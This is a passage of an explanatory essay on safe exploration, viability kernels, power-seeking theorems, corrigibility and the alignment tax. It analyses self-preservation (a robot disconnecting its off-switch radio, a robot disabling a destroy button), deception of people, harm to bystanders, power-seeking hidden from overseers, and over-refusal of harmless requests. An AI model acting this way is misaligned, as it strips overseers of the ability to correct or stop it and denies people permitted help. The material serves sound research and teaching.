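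Several methods from 2026 avoid this impasse by giving the agent a better starting point. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is safe under every model of the dynamics the agent considers plausible. The designer also sets a budget $d$ for the total cost of unsafe behaviour. The agent may take an action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

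Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the current run. $\bar Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed over to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over at once. As the agent collects data, the estimate becomes less pessimistic and the agent can do more by itself.

The agent practises in a simulation built from its own model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives only a low estimate of the reward that policy would still collect, so it learns to avoid triggering the takeover whenever it can do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the expected cost stays within its limit throughout learning, with high probability, and the agent converges to the best policy within that limit. *Sampling-Based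 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on policies known from the start to be safe. These remain permitted in every later episode, so the agent always has a safe policy to follow.

Other methods start from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) relies on the region where a learned model is certain of its predictions, and expands that region as data comes in. Eisele and colleagues, whose filtered agents failed at least a hundred times less often than the alternatives, use the same principle. But they first collected 30,000 steps of data for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without any safety constraints. Their failure counts exclude this stage, both for their own method and for its competitors, so the low counts only describe learning that starts with plenty of data.

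The filter was also still too cautious. In tests with the cart, the model predicted the next state accurately both where its uncertainty was low and in a much larger surrounding area, but the filter kept the agent out of that surrounding area.

### The wrong list of failures

Even an exact kernel is of little use if the designer has chosen the wrong failure set. If the set includes harmless states, the agent loses reward without becoming safer. Eisele and colleagues' walker, for instance, fails if its body rises above a certain height. The limit is stricter than in the standard version of the task, and the researchers note that it reduces the reward the walker can earn because the walker can't jump as high. Losing that reward is reasonable in a room with a low ceiling but unnecessary outdoors.

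A failure set may also be too strict in one respect and incomplete in another. The anaesthesia system's failure set covers low blood pressure and too much propofol, but not too little anaesthesia. The system was therefore working as specified when it withheld the drug from most of the simulated patients. A doctor would have to notice the problem and decide what to do.

Designers can try to infer the failure set from the behaviour of someone who already avoids it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) tests this in a small grid world. Safe demonstrations show only which cells are permitted, and after four demonstrations, 256 different failure sets were still possible. If the demonstrator is also assumed to have taken the most efficient safe route, any more efficient route must cross a forbidden cell. Adding this assumption reduced the possibilities to three.

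Two cells remained uncertain. At least one of them must be forbidden, but no further demonstration could show whether it was the first, the second or both, because every more efficient route that crossed one also crossed the other. A cautious designer will forbid both and may lose a useful route, but a designer who permits one may be permitting a dangerous cell.

Leaving a harm out of the constraints is worse, because the agent can then do damage while keeping all its options. Suppose the battery robot that crosses a fire exit on its way to distance 3 knocks somebody over on one crossing in a hundred. In 10,000 steps it makes about 1,667 trips and 3,333 crossings, and knocks over about 33 people. It never leaves the kernel, and the collisions don't lower its return. The rule that keeps the robot from stranding itself also prolongs the harm, since a reckless robot that stranded itself on its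 first trip would have crossed the exit only once.

The designer could add knocking people over to the failure set. But every crossing carries some risk of this, so a strict rule would forbid all the useful trips.

### When nothing is certainly safe

A strict rule can leave an agent with nothing useful to do, or with an empty kernel. Yousefi and colleagues warn that this could happen in anaesthesia if a designer treated the differences between patients as arbitrary disturbances. Eisele and colleagues face a similar problem because the random noise in their systems has no upper limit, so no policy can be certain to avoid failure for ever. They therefore use a weaker kernel,

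$$\mathcal V_{T,\delta}=\{s:\ \text{some policy avoids failure for } T \text{ steps with probability at least } 1-\delta\}.$$

This kernel need not be empty, but the designer now has to choose $\delta$, the tolerated probability of failure, and the agent's return depends on that choice. If the battery robot's wheels slip on one step in a hundred, each visit to distance 3 earns 2 points and has about a 3 per cent chance of stranding the robot. If the designer limits the probability that the robot is ever stranded, it makes a fixed number of visits and then stays at the dock.

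| Tolerated probability of stranding | Visits the robot can plan | Reward from those visits, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 22 | 44 |

More reward now always requires more risk. The designer can use viability theory to work out which visits a given limit permits, but not to choose the limit, which depends on how bad it would be to lose the robot.

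The period that the limit covers matters as much as its size. If the designer applies a 5 per cent risk limit to each trip instead of to the robot's whole life, every trip is allowed, and the robot has a 95 per cent chance of being stranded within 100 visits. A guarantee for the next $T$ steps that restarts at every step therefore does little to limit long-run risk. Wendl and colleagues' rule partly avoids this by counting the cost already incurred against the budget, but only within a single run.

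Setting the tolerated probability of failure to zero doesn't prevent all failures. The learning method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses a neural network to estimate how likely each action is to end in failure. Agents still failed with the limit set to zero, mainly because the network's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

### Rivals who take the risk

Suppose 100 safe agents and 100 risky ones all start at size 1. A safe agent grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. A risky one grows by a factor of 1.5 but has a 10 per cent chance of ruin each round, independently of the others. A ruined agent drops to size 0 and stays there. The average results after 20 rounds are as follows.

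| | 100 safe agents | 100 risky agents |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 100 | about 12 |
| Size of each survivor | 38 | 3,325 |
| Total size of the group | 3,834 | 40,427 |

Playing safe gives an agent a better chance of surviving, since about 88 of the 100 risky agents are gone by the end. But the risky group holds over ten times as much in total as the safe group, and the largest agent is almost certain to be a risky one. An investor with a small stake in every agent would therefore prefer the risky group. A market that rewards size and doesn't count the agents that disappeared would also favor it.

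The risky group has the higher expected total because its average growth, including the ruined agents, is $0.9\times1.5=1.35$ per round. That average stays above the other group's 1.2 as long as the chance of ruin per round is below 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, the two groups have the same expected total, although only about one risky agent in a hundred survives all 20 rounds.

The lead becomes less secure as the contest goes on. By round 48, it is more likely than not that all 100 risky agents have been ruined. After 100 rounds, the chance that even one is left is about 0.3 per cent. The group's expected total is still far higher than that of the safe agents, but only because any survivor's total would be enormous. The safe agents will almost certainly have outlasted all their rivals, unless newcomers keep replacing the ruined ones.

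So far, ruin has harmed only the agent that took the risk. If one agent's ruin instead destroys everyone, and one of 100 agents takes the risk while the other 99 play safe, the chance that they all survive 20 rounds is only 12 per cent. The expected size of each safe agent falls from 38 to less than 5, and the expected total for all 100 falls from 3,834 to 866. The safe agents' kernel is empty in the strict sense, because a rival can ruin them whatever they do.

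Yet the agent that takes the risk raises its own expected size from 38 to 404. However many others are already taking risks, switching from safe to risky multiplies an agent's expected size after 20 rounds by about 10.5. If every agent follows this reasoning, their chance of surviving even the first round is about 1 in 38,000. Agents that put survival first would avoid this outcome, but only if all of them did so. (A later section discusses races between AI developers.)

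Partial harm to others can also reverse the result. Suppose the risky agent's ruin shrinks each of the 99 safe agents by the same percentage. The risk then lowers the expected total for all 100 agents if they shrink by more than about 11 per cent.

A fine for causing such harm would come too late, because a ruined agent could not pay it. The agent would have to be charged for taking the risk, before any harm occurs. In this example, an agent that cares only about its expected size would stop taking the risk if the charge were more than one ninth of its size in every round.

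## Whose options are preserved

A designer can fill a failure set with harms to the agent, to its owner or to strangers, and the kernel algorithm treats them all the same way. An agent can therefore stay viable and earn a high return while harming the people around it.

### When being switched off counts as failure

Suppose the battery robot's designer wants it to keep working and adds "switched off" to the failure set, which already contains "out of power". A supervisor can switch the robot off by radio at any step. At the dock, the robot can use one step to disconnect its radio, and the disconnection takes effect before the supervisor can press the switch.

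While the radio works, the supervisor might press the switch during the next step, so waiting and starting a trip both risk failure. Disconnecting the radio is therefore the only viable action under the strict definition of the kernel. If the robot proposed to start a trip, a perfect safety filter would make it disconnect the radio first.

The reward also favours disconnecting the radio. At a discount factor of 0.99, the safe trips are worth 33.16 to a robot that nobody can switch off, but only 16.57 if the supervisor has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off at each step. Disconnecting the radio takes one step and gives a return of 32.83. Safety, as this designer defined it, therefore does not conflict with performance at all, even though the supervisor can no longer stop the robot.

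The reward alone would have been enough to make the robot avoid shutdown, since a robot that is off receives no reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an AI system that seeks power will avoid shutdown under nearly every definition of power, because a system that cannot act has no power.

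### Power as average attainable utility

Coffee and parcels are only two goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best policies have in common across many goals. They define the power of a state as the agent's average attainable utility there, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

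The average is over reward functions $R$, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the agent's best return from state $s$ under $R$. The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't influence it. The factor in front turns the total reward into a kind of average per step, which stays finite even for agents that barely discount future rewards.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there picks the better one, so its power is 2/3. With three such states, its power is 3/4.

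The main argument doesn't need random rewards. Suppose an agent must end up permanently off, at home or in the garden, and cares only about its long-run average reward. If a reward function makes being off the best of the three, swapping the rewards for being off and being at home makes home the best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and being off is best in two of them. With 99 alternatives to being off, shutdown is best in only 1% of the arrangements.

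Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They prove that if one set of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A final "state" may also be a cycle that the agent repeats forever.

They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of final patterns by going elsewhere. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's actual score. For agents that discount later rewards, the timing of each route matters too, so the argument also requires the routes to match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetries.

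### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and follows the best possible policy. Even then, the most powerful state isn't always the best one to enter. In one of the paper's examples, going north lets an agent settle in any of three places, while going north-east lets it settle in only two of them. Going north leads to more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But for two-thirds of reward functions, the best place is one of those two, so going north would be a detour.

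The argument also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that avoids harmful power-seeking. They also say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the wider case for power-seeking AI as a threat to human existence needs a strong version of the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. In his view, neither the theorems nor the leading informal defence establishes one. In the garden example, the symmetry shows that most reward functions favour staying on, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one of them, and staying on falls far short of taking control of other people's resources.

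*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theorems make narrow assumptions about the decisions an agent faces and about its goal, which must be a discounted sum of separate rewards. But it uses a different formal framework to defend the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. It doesn't defend the further claim that this makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

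Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theorems to training. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Training rewards can rule out only goals that conflict with what happened in training, so many goals remain that differ in the new situation.

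One answer is to train against power-seeking directly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes seriously the possibility that this isn't very hard for developers who try, since human power-seeking evolved without anyone trying to prevent it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues, however, that power-seeking often leads to results that earn reward, so negative feedback may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching. It also cites a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This finding shows that training can produce power-seeking when the reward favours it, but not how often the behaviour survives training designed to remove it.

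### Counting the loss of the switch as failure

A designer can change the failure set to describe what people lose. For the battery robot, this means replacing "switched off" with "radio disconnected". A filter then rejects disconnecting the radio and allows the safe trips, so the supervisor can stop the robot. The constraint is binding, and it reduces the robot's best return on the stated reward by about half, from 32.83 to 16.57.

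People's ability to shut a system down limits many other harms. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues that a system that seeks power in other ways but doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would switch it off as soon as they noticed. It would also have no reason to deceive them to stay on. This relies on people noticing in time, and the robot that knocks people over at the fire exit does its damage before anyone can reach the switch.

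Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer for agents that would otherwise resist changes to their goals. The layer is meant to make them *corrigible*, meaning that they don't resist when authorised people correct them. He proved that it works in a large set of worlds without hostile forces, and that his agents have an incentive to protect its key parts. In hostile worlds, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer. The battery robot has the same problem if a thief could cut its radio at any moment. No action is then certain to keep the radio working, so the strict kernel is empty.

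Even if the switch works perfectly, a supervisor who believes a false report that all is well has no reason to press it. The failure set covers false reports only if the designer thought of them.

### Penalising gains in power

The penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so an agent has less reason to disable its off switch. The symmetry argument helps explain why this can work even with arbitrary auxiliary goals, since staying on helps with most of them.

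The penalty may still be too small to stop the battery robot. Suppose the robot's one auxiliary goal is to make its usual trips, and the penalty compares each action with leaving the radio alone. Disconnecting the radio raises the robot's attainable utility from 16.57 to 32.83, or by 98 per cent. With the usual weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.66. The robot gains 16.26 in reward by disconnecting the radio, so it will do so unless the weight exceeds 16.57.

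*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a way to choose the weight by adjusting it while the agent is running, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone must still be able to recognise those outcomes.

A penalty on all gains also discourages useful ones. The eight-unit battery that let the robot reach distance 4 and return safely would increase the robot's attainable utility for many goals, so the penalty discourages installing it, even if the supervisor wants parcels from distance 4. The agent's own abilities are a poor guide to what the supervisor can do, which the next method measures directly.

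### Rewarding an agent for people's options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add a person's empowerment, roughly the range of outcomes she can bring about, to an assistant's reward:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c\,\mathfrak E_{\text{person}}.$$

The weight $c$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts. The assistant doesn't need to know her goal to help. If heavy objects block a corridor, it can clear them so she can walk wherever she likes.

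The first test used a simulated person at the centre of a grid, trapped by four blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant aimed for empowerment, she reached her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer her goal from two candidates also always succeeded when the true goal was one of the two, and averaged only 2.57 steps. When the true goal was not one of the two, the success rate fell to 55 per cent. Sometimes the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue, and neither made progress.

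Twenty people then played a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could change their commands. Since exact empowerment takes too long to calculate, the researchers rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft could reach in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with this one. They also said it made parts of the task easier. They reported more control too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

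When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the players and kept the craft hovering. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, but a landed one can't, so the copilot preserved the players' options by stopping them from landing, which was their goal.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals a person could reach instead of distinguishable outcomes. The earlier section on measures of options gave their formula for one person. For several people, they combine the scores so that a large gain for one person can't easily make up for another's loss. If $X_h$ is roughly the number of goals that person $h$ can reliably reach, the robot's reward is

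$$U=-\Big(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h}\Big)^{\eta},\qquad \eta>1.$$

Someone who can choose between two goals adds 1/2 to the sum. If the robot leaves her with only one goal, she adds 1. Another person who already has two or more goals adds at most 1/2, so giving him even a million new options can't lower the sum enough to compensate. The exponent $\eta$ discourages the robot from giving people much power at one time and little at another.

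In all five training runs in a small grid world, a robot with this aim learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way so that a person could pass. The robot didn't know where she wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also calculate that if people made mistakes 10 per cent of the time and were fairly patient, such a robot would ask for confirmation twice before obeying an order.

Yet the robot may refuse to let people destroy it. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and, at each step, has a 1 per cent chance of pressing a pause button and a 1 per cent chance of pressing a destroy button. The robot disables both buttons if she could reach only about one goal without it. Otherwise it usually enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help her again. Even if the chance of her pressing the destroy button is only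 0.1 per cent per step, the robot enables it only if she could reach at least about 92 of the 100 goals alone. Her control over the robot therefore depends on the robot's estimate of how useful it is to her, and an overestimate would lead it to disable buttons she needs.

The robot may also mislead people. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by choosing the opposite of the other. If the robot can make each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate. Each then has a 3/4 chance of reaching her goal. With accurate expectations, one person would be certain to reach her goal and the other would have a 1/3 chance. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase people's combined power.

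### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one user may not account for anyone else's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes. They trained each assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to serve the goal it inferred from the user's actions. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random, in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

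| What the assistant can do | Aim: user's empowerment | Aim: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the assistant's aim matters. The researchers suggest that an assistant working towards an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to remove it. An assistant that maximises empowerment assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to freeze them. More ability did not always mean more harm, because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking somebody else.

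Some of the losses came from neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, so the assistant left the box there. The comparison counts this as a loss because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident.

The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. There is no neutral way to weight one person's empowerment against another's, and the assistant must know what every bystander is able to do.

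Heitzig and Potham's formula includes everyone, but it can still favour one person when doubling a person's share of a resource more than doubles their power. Suppose a whole unit of the resource gives a person a real choice between two goals, while half a unit gives only a quarter as much power on their logarithmic scale. Their robot then gives the whole unit to one of two people and nothing to the other.

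### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines a working switch with a penalty on impact and puts both above the task. His agent has five aims, in this order:

1. Deference: wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Switch access: leave the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: tell people only what is true.
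4. Low impact: avoid irreversible changes, as measured by a version of the attainable utility penalty for agents that are unsure of their state.
5. The task itself.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these aims,

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i U_i,\qquad \alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0.$$

The task score always lies between $-B$ and $B$, so a designer can set the weights far enough apart that no success at the task makes up for breaking a higher rule. For example, acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, which reduces the total score by $2\alpha_1$. If $B$ is 10 and $\alpha_5$ is 1, the task can add at most 20. A deference weight above 10, plus enough to offset any gains on the other aims, is therefore sufficient.

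Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the off switch, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. He also proves that no single reward function meets all the usual requirements for a corrigible agent in every world that contains a shutdown action, a way to tamper with rewards and catastrophes that earn reward. His own weighted sum is also a single number, but most of it measures how the agent behaves towards people rather than how well it does the task.

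The agent is slower because it always waits for approval. If one approval at the dock covers a whole trip and takes one step, the battery robot's return falls from 33.16 to 28.28, with a discount factor of 0.99 and nobody switching the robot off. If every move needs its own approval, the robot also uses charge while it waits away from the dock, so it can go no farther than distance 1 and earns nothing. At distance 3 with charge 3, waiting leaves it too little charge to return to the dock.

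The agent also gives up any task whose impact exceeds a set minimum, however valuable, if it has a lower-impact alternative. In return, Nayebi guarantees only that the expected benefit to people is not negative. Even this requires an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse on average than shutdown, and shutdown itself must do no harm on average. Without such an overseer, a perfectly corrigible agent can be harmful, and a beneficial agent need not be corrigible. Over many rounds, the guarantee is informative only if the agent's lowest task utility is at least the maximum that a single step can yield, which is a demanding condition.

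### When the agent's options are also people's options

People's options can grow along with the agent's if people can direct what the agent newly becomes able to do. Let $D(s)$ be the set of agent policies that a person can bring about by giving an order or pressing a switch. Her best chance of reaching goal $k$ is

$$C_k(s)=\max_{\pi_A\in D(s)}\ \max_{\pi_H}\ P(\text{goal }k\mid s,\pi_A,\pi_H),$$

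where $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_H$ is her own. If a new ability adds policies to $D(s)$ and removes none, this chance can't fall for any goal, because a search through more policies can't give a worse result. It rises for every goal that one of the new policies serves better.

An eight-unit battery meets this condition if the robot still follows orders, since the supervisor can now send it to distance 4. Disconnecting the radio gives the robot more options but removes "switch off" from $D(s)$. A new ability may also leave $D(s)$ unchanged. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens boxes of switches, and only the robot can read most of the switches' labels. It gives the person it serves the switches that person can read and keeps the rest, so it ends up with more power than the person.

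When several people are involved, the condition must hold for each of them, whatever orders the others give. If an assistant becomes able to freeze a bystander and its user can order it to, the user's options may grow, but the bystander's shrink. The bystander is protected only if she can veto the order or the assistant refuses it.

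## What this shows about the alignment tax

Restricting an AI system's actions to make it safe is only one part of the alignment tax. LessWrong's entry on the term also includes developers' time and extra computing. Viability theory concerns only the restrictions on actions, not how many researchers a safety project needs or how long the project takes.

### Sorting the costs

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Researchers can reduce it by making aligned systems cheaper or more capable, or developers can agree to pay it. Jan Leike divides the tax itself into three kinds:

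- The performance tax is how much worse the aligned system is at its tasks.
- The development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning it, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate its answers.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into one that is aligned well enough to release.

In his 2024 writing on "safety tax functions", Owen Cotton-Barratt treats the tax as depending on how capable the system is. A program that runs a laboratory may need far more safety work than one that only drafts letters. So even if today's systems turn out to need little work to align, later ones may need more.

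| Cost | Kind of tax | Does the viability argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The system may not take an action that would end its own work | Performance | Yes. The cost is zero if a best policy avoids the action anyway |
| The system may not take a harmful action that would leave it free to carry on | Performance | No, unless somebody makes the harm costly to the system |
| A filter blocks harmless actions by mistake | Performance | Partly. A least-restrictive filter would avoid this cost, but developers may not be able to build one |
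| Safety training weakens unrelated skills | Performance | No |
| Safety work takes researchers, human feedback and computing | Development | No |
| The developer trains or releases the system later | Time | Only indirectly. Waiting may prevent an irreversible mistake, but the lost time is still a cost |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's customer database. A rule against deleting the only copy barely limits the agent, because it needs the database for its next job. A rule against reading customers' private messages may make it less effective on every job, because the messages would help it and reading them wouldn't stop it from doing later jobs.

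### Skills lost in safety training

Most measurements of the alignment tax for language models concern the fourth row. Researchers test a model's ordinary skills, train it to be safer, and test it again. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

$$T=\max\big(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J$ is the average score on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training and $\theta$ for those afterwards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the plain difference, which is negative if the model improves. The choice matters when researchers average over several models. If one model loses 2 points and another gains 2, the average tax is 1 by the first definition and 0 by the second.

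Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found a large loss of capability in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained their main model, which had 32 billion parameters, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. One version of the training set used a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other used long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on competition and other mathematics problems and on advanced science questions, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

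| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then short refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then long safety reasoning | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but the model lost more reasoning ability than it had gained from reasoning training. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost reasoning ability rather than computing cost.

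An alignment tax doesn't guarantee more safety. Training LIMO, another 32-billion-parameter model, on long safety reasoning lowered its science score from 49.49 to 41.41 per cent, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The same training lowered the science score of a third model, made by DeepSeek, by only about one point, but 42.1 per cent of its answers were still harmful.

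The harmful score also depends on what the test counts as harm. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions is a request for a Spanish swear word. A language student might reasonably want to know, so a model that refuses has become less useful without obviously becoming safer.

### Why this is interference and not a loss of options

A rule against answering harmful questions doesn't forbid a model to solve mathematics problems. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before safety training, and consider the policy

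$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}\text{refuse} & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmful request,}\\ \pi_0(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This policy never helps with a harmful request. It gets exactly the same reasoning score as the original model because the reasoning tests contain only harmless questions, so the safety rule does not limit the score a model can get on these tests. The model lost 31 points to short refusals because of the way the researchers trained it.

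Training changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, so an update that makes refusals more likely can also disturb the parameters behind its mathematics. Sun, Zhang and colleagues compare this with the forgetting that occurs when a neural network learns one task after another. They consider interference one important cause of the tax, along with poor data, badly chosen objectives and overly broad refusals. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model may also have learned from the short, fixed reasoning to think less about every question.

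The viability argument doesn't predict this loss or show how to prevent it. A separate safety filter would avoid interference because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but it needs extra computation every time the model runs.

The combined policy assumes that the model can tell which requests are harmful. Suppose a medical student and a poisoner send the same question about a toxin, and the model knows nothing else about them. It has to treat them alike, so a rule against helping the poisoner also makes the model less helpful to the student. Better training can't remove this tradeoff unless the model has more information about who is asking.

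### Training that protects other skills

An older remedy for interference is to mix ordinary data into the safety training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, an early model that it trained to follow instructions. Newer methods also change the updates themselves. Let $g_s$ be the change in the parameters that would improve safety fastest, and $g_r$ the change that would improve reasoning fastest. Sun, Liu and colleagues replace $g_s$ with

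$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min\big(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle\big)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

When the two changes conflict, the inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative and the formula removes the conflicting part of the safety update. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged.

For example, imagine a model with two parameters, whose reasoning improves when the second one increases. A safety update of $(3,-2)$ would harm reasoning, so the method changes it to $(3,0)$. This protects reasoning, but the model becomes safer more slowly, because for a small step the improvement in safety is proportional to $\langle g_s,\tilde g_s\rangle$, which falls from 13 to 9.

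To limit this slowdown, Sun, Liu and colleagues compute $g_r$ from the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety update. This keeps more of the safety update but may not protect the skills that safety training damages most.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues take a stricter approach. They use small sets of ordinary data to estimate several directions that matter for general ability, then remove every part of the safety update that lies along them. In the example, this would also change $(3,2)$ to $(3,0)$, even though the original update would have improved reasoning.

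Both methods rely on an approximation that is accurate only for small steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the total tax satisfies

$$T\;\le\;\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\|d_t\|^2,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $d_t$ is the combined safety and reasoning update, and $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the reasoning score can change. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps halves this limit, provided the updates $d_t$ stay the same size, but it also doubles the amount of computing.

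They tested the method on models made by DeepSeek. In the table, the general score is the average of two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects. For the largest model, they report only the MMLU score.

| Parameters | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 |
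| 671 billion | 86.63 (MMLU only) | 85.29 (MMLU only) |

These losses are much smaller than those Huang and colleagues found, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80. Five other methods left the same model with general scores between 59.95 and 63.49, a drop of between 2 and 5.5 points.

Sun, Liu and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated, which is too strong. Two of the four models still showed a tax by the researchers' own definition. Some scores on individual tests also changed more than the averages did. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.76 to 33.73. The 14-billion-parameter model's average would have fallen instead of rising if the model had solved one fewer problem in a 30-question mathematics competition.

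The comparison with the original model also gives the method an advantage, because the new model was trained on ordinary reasoning problems as well as safety data. A model given the same amount of training on reasoning alone might have improved more. A developer deciding whether to include safety training would need to know how that model performs.

Most of the remaining alignment tax comes from refusing harmless requests. In three tests that used harmless but suspicious-looking requests, the original model refused 4.67 per cent. After safety training it refused 47.67 per cent, and after additional training on harmless requests it still refused 22.33 per cent. A model that refuses harmless requests resembles a safety filter that overrides viable actions. Reasoning tests don't detect this problem because their questions, such as geometry problems, don't look like attacks.

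Sun, Zhang and colleagues report their results as an average gain over the original model across tests of safety and general ability. The standard sequence of safety training produced a gain of 33.98 per cent for one model and 19.74 per cent for another, while their method produced gains of 42.74 and 32.98 per cent. That is a better combination of safety and general ability, but we can't tell from a combined average whether the models lost any general ability.

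### Can the tax be negative?

Some alignment researchers argue that safety work can make a system more capable, so the alignment tax could be negative. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. A raw language model only continues the text it receives. This training made GPT-4 less harmful and far more useful than the raw version, and competing companies adopted the method because their products needed it.

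They also point to OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, which was better than earlier models at hard problems and at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. They credit a training method that rewards each step of the reasoning, though OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm that the company used this method.

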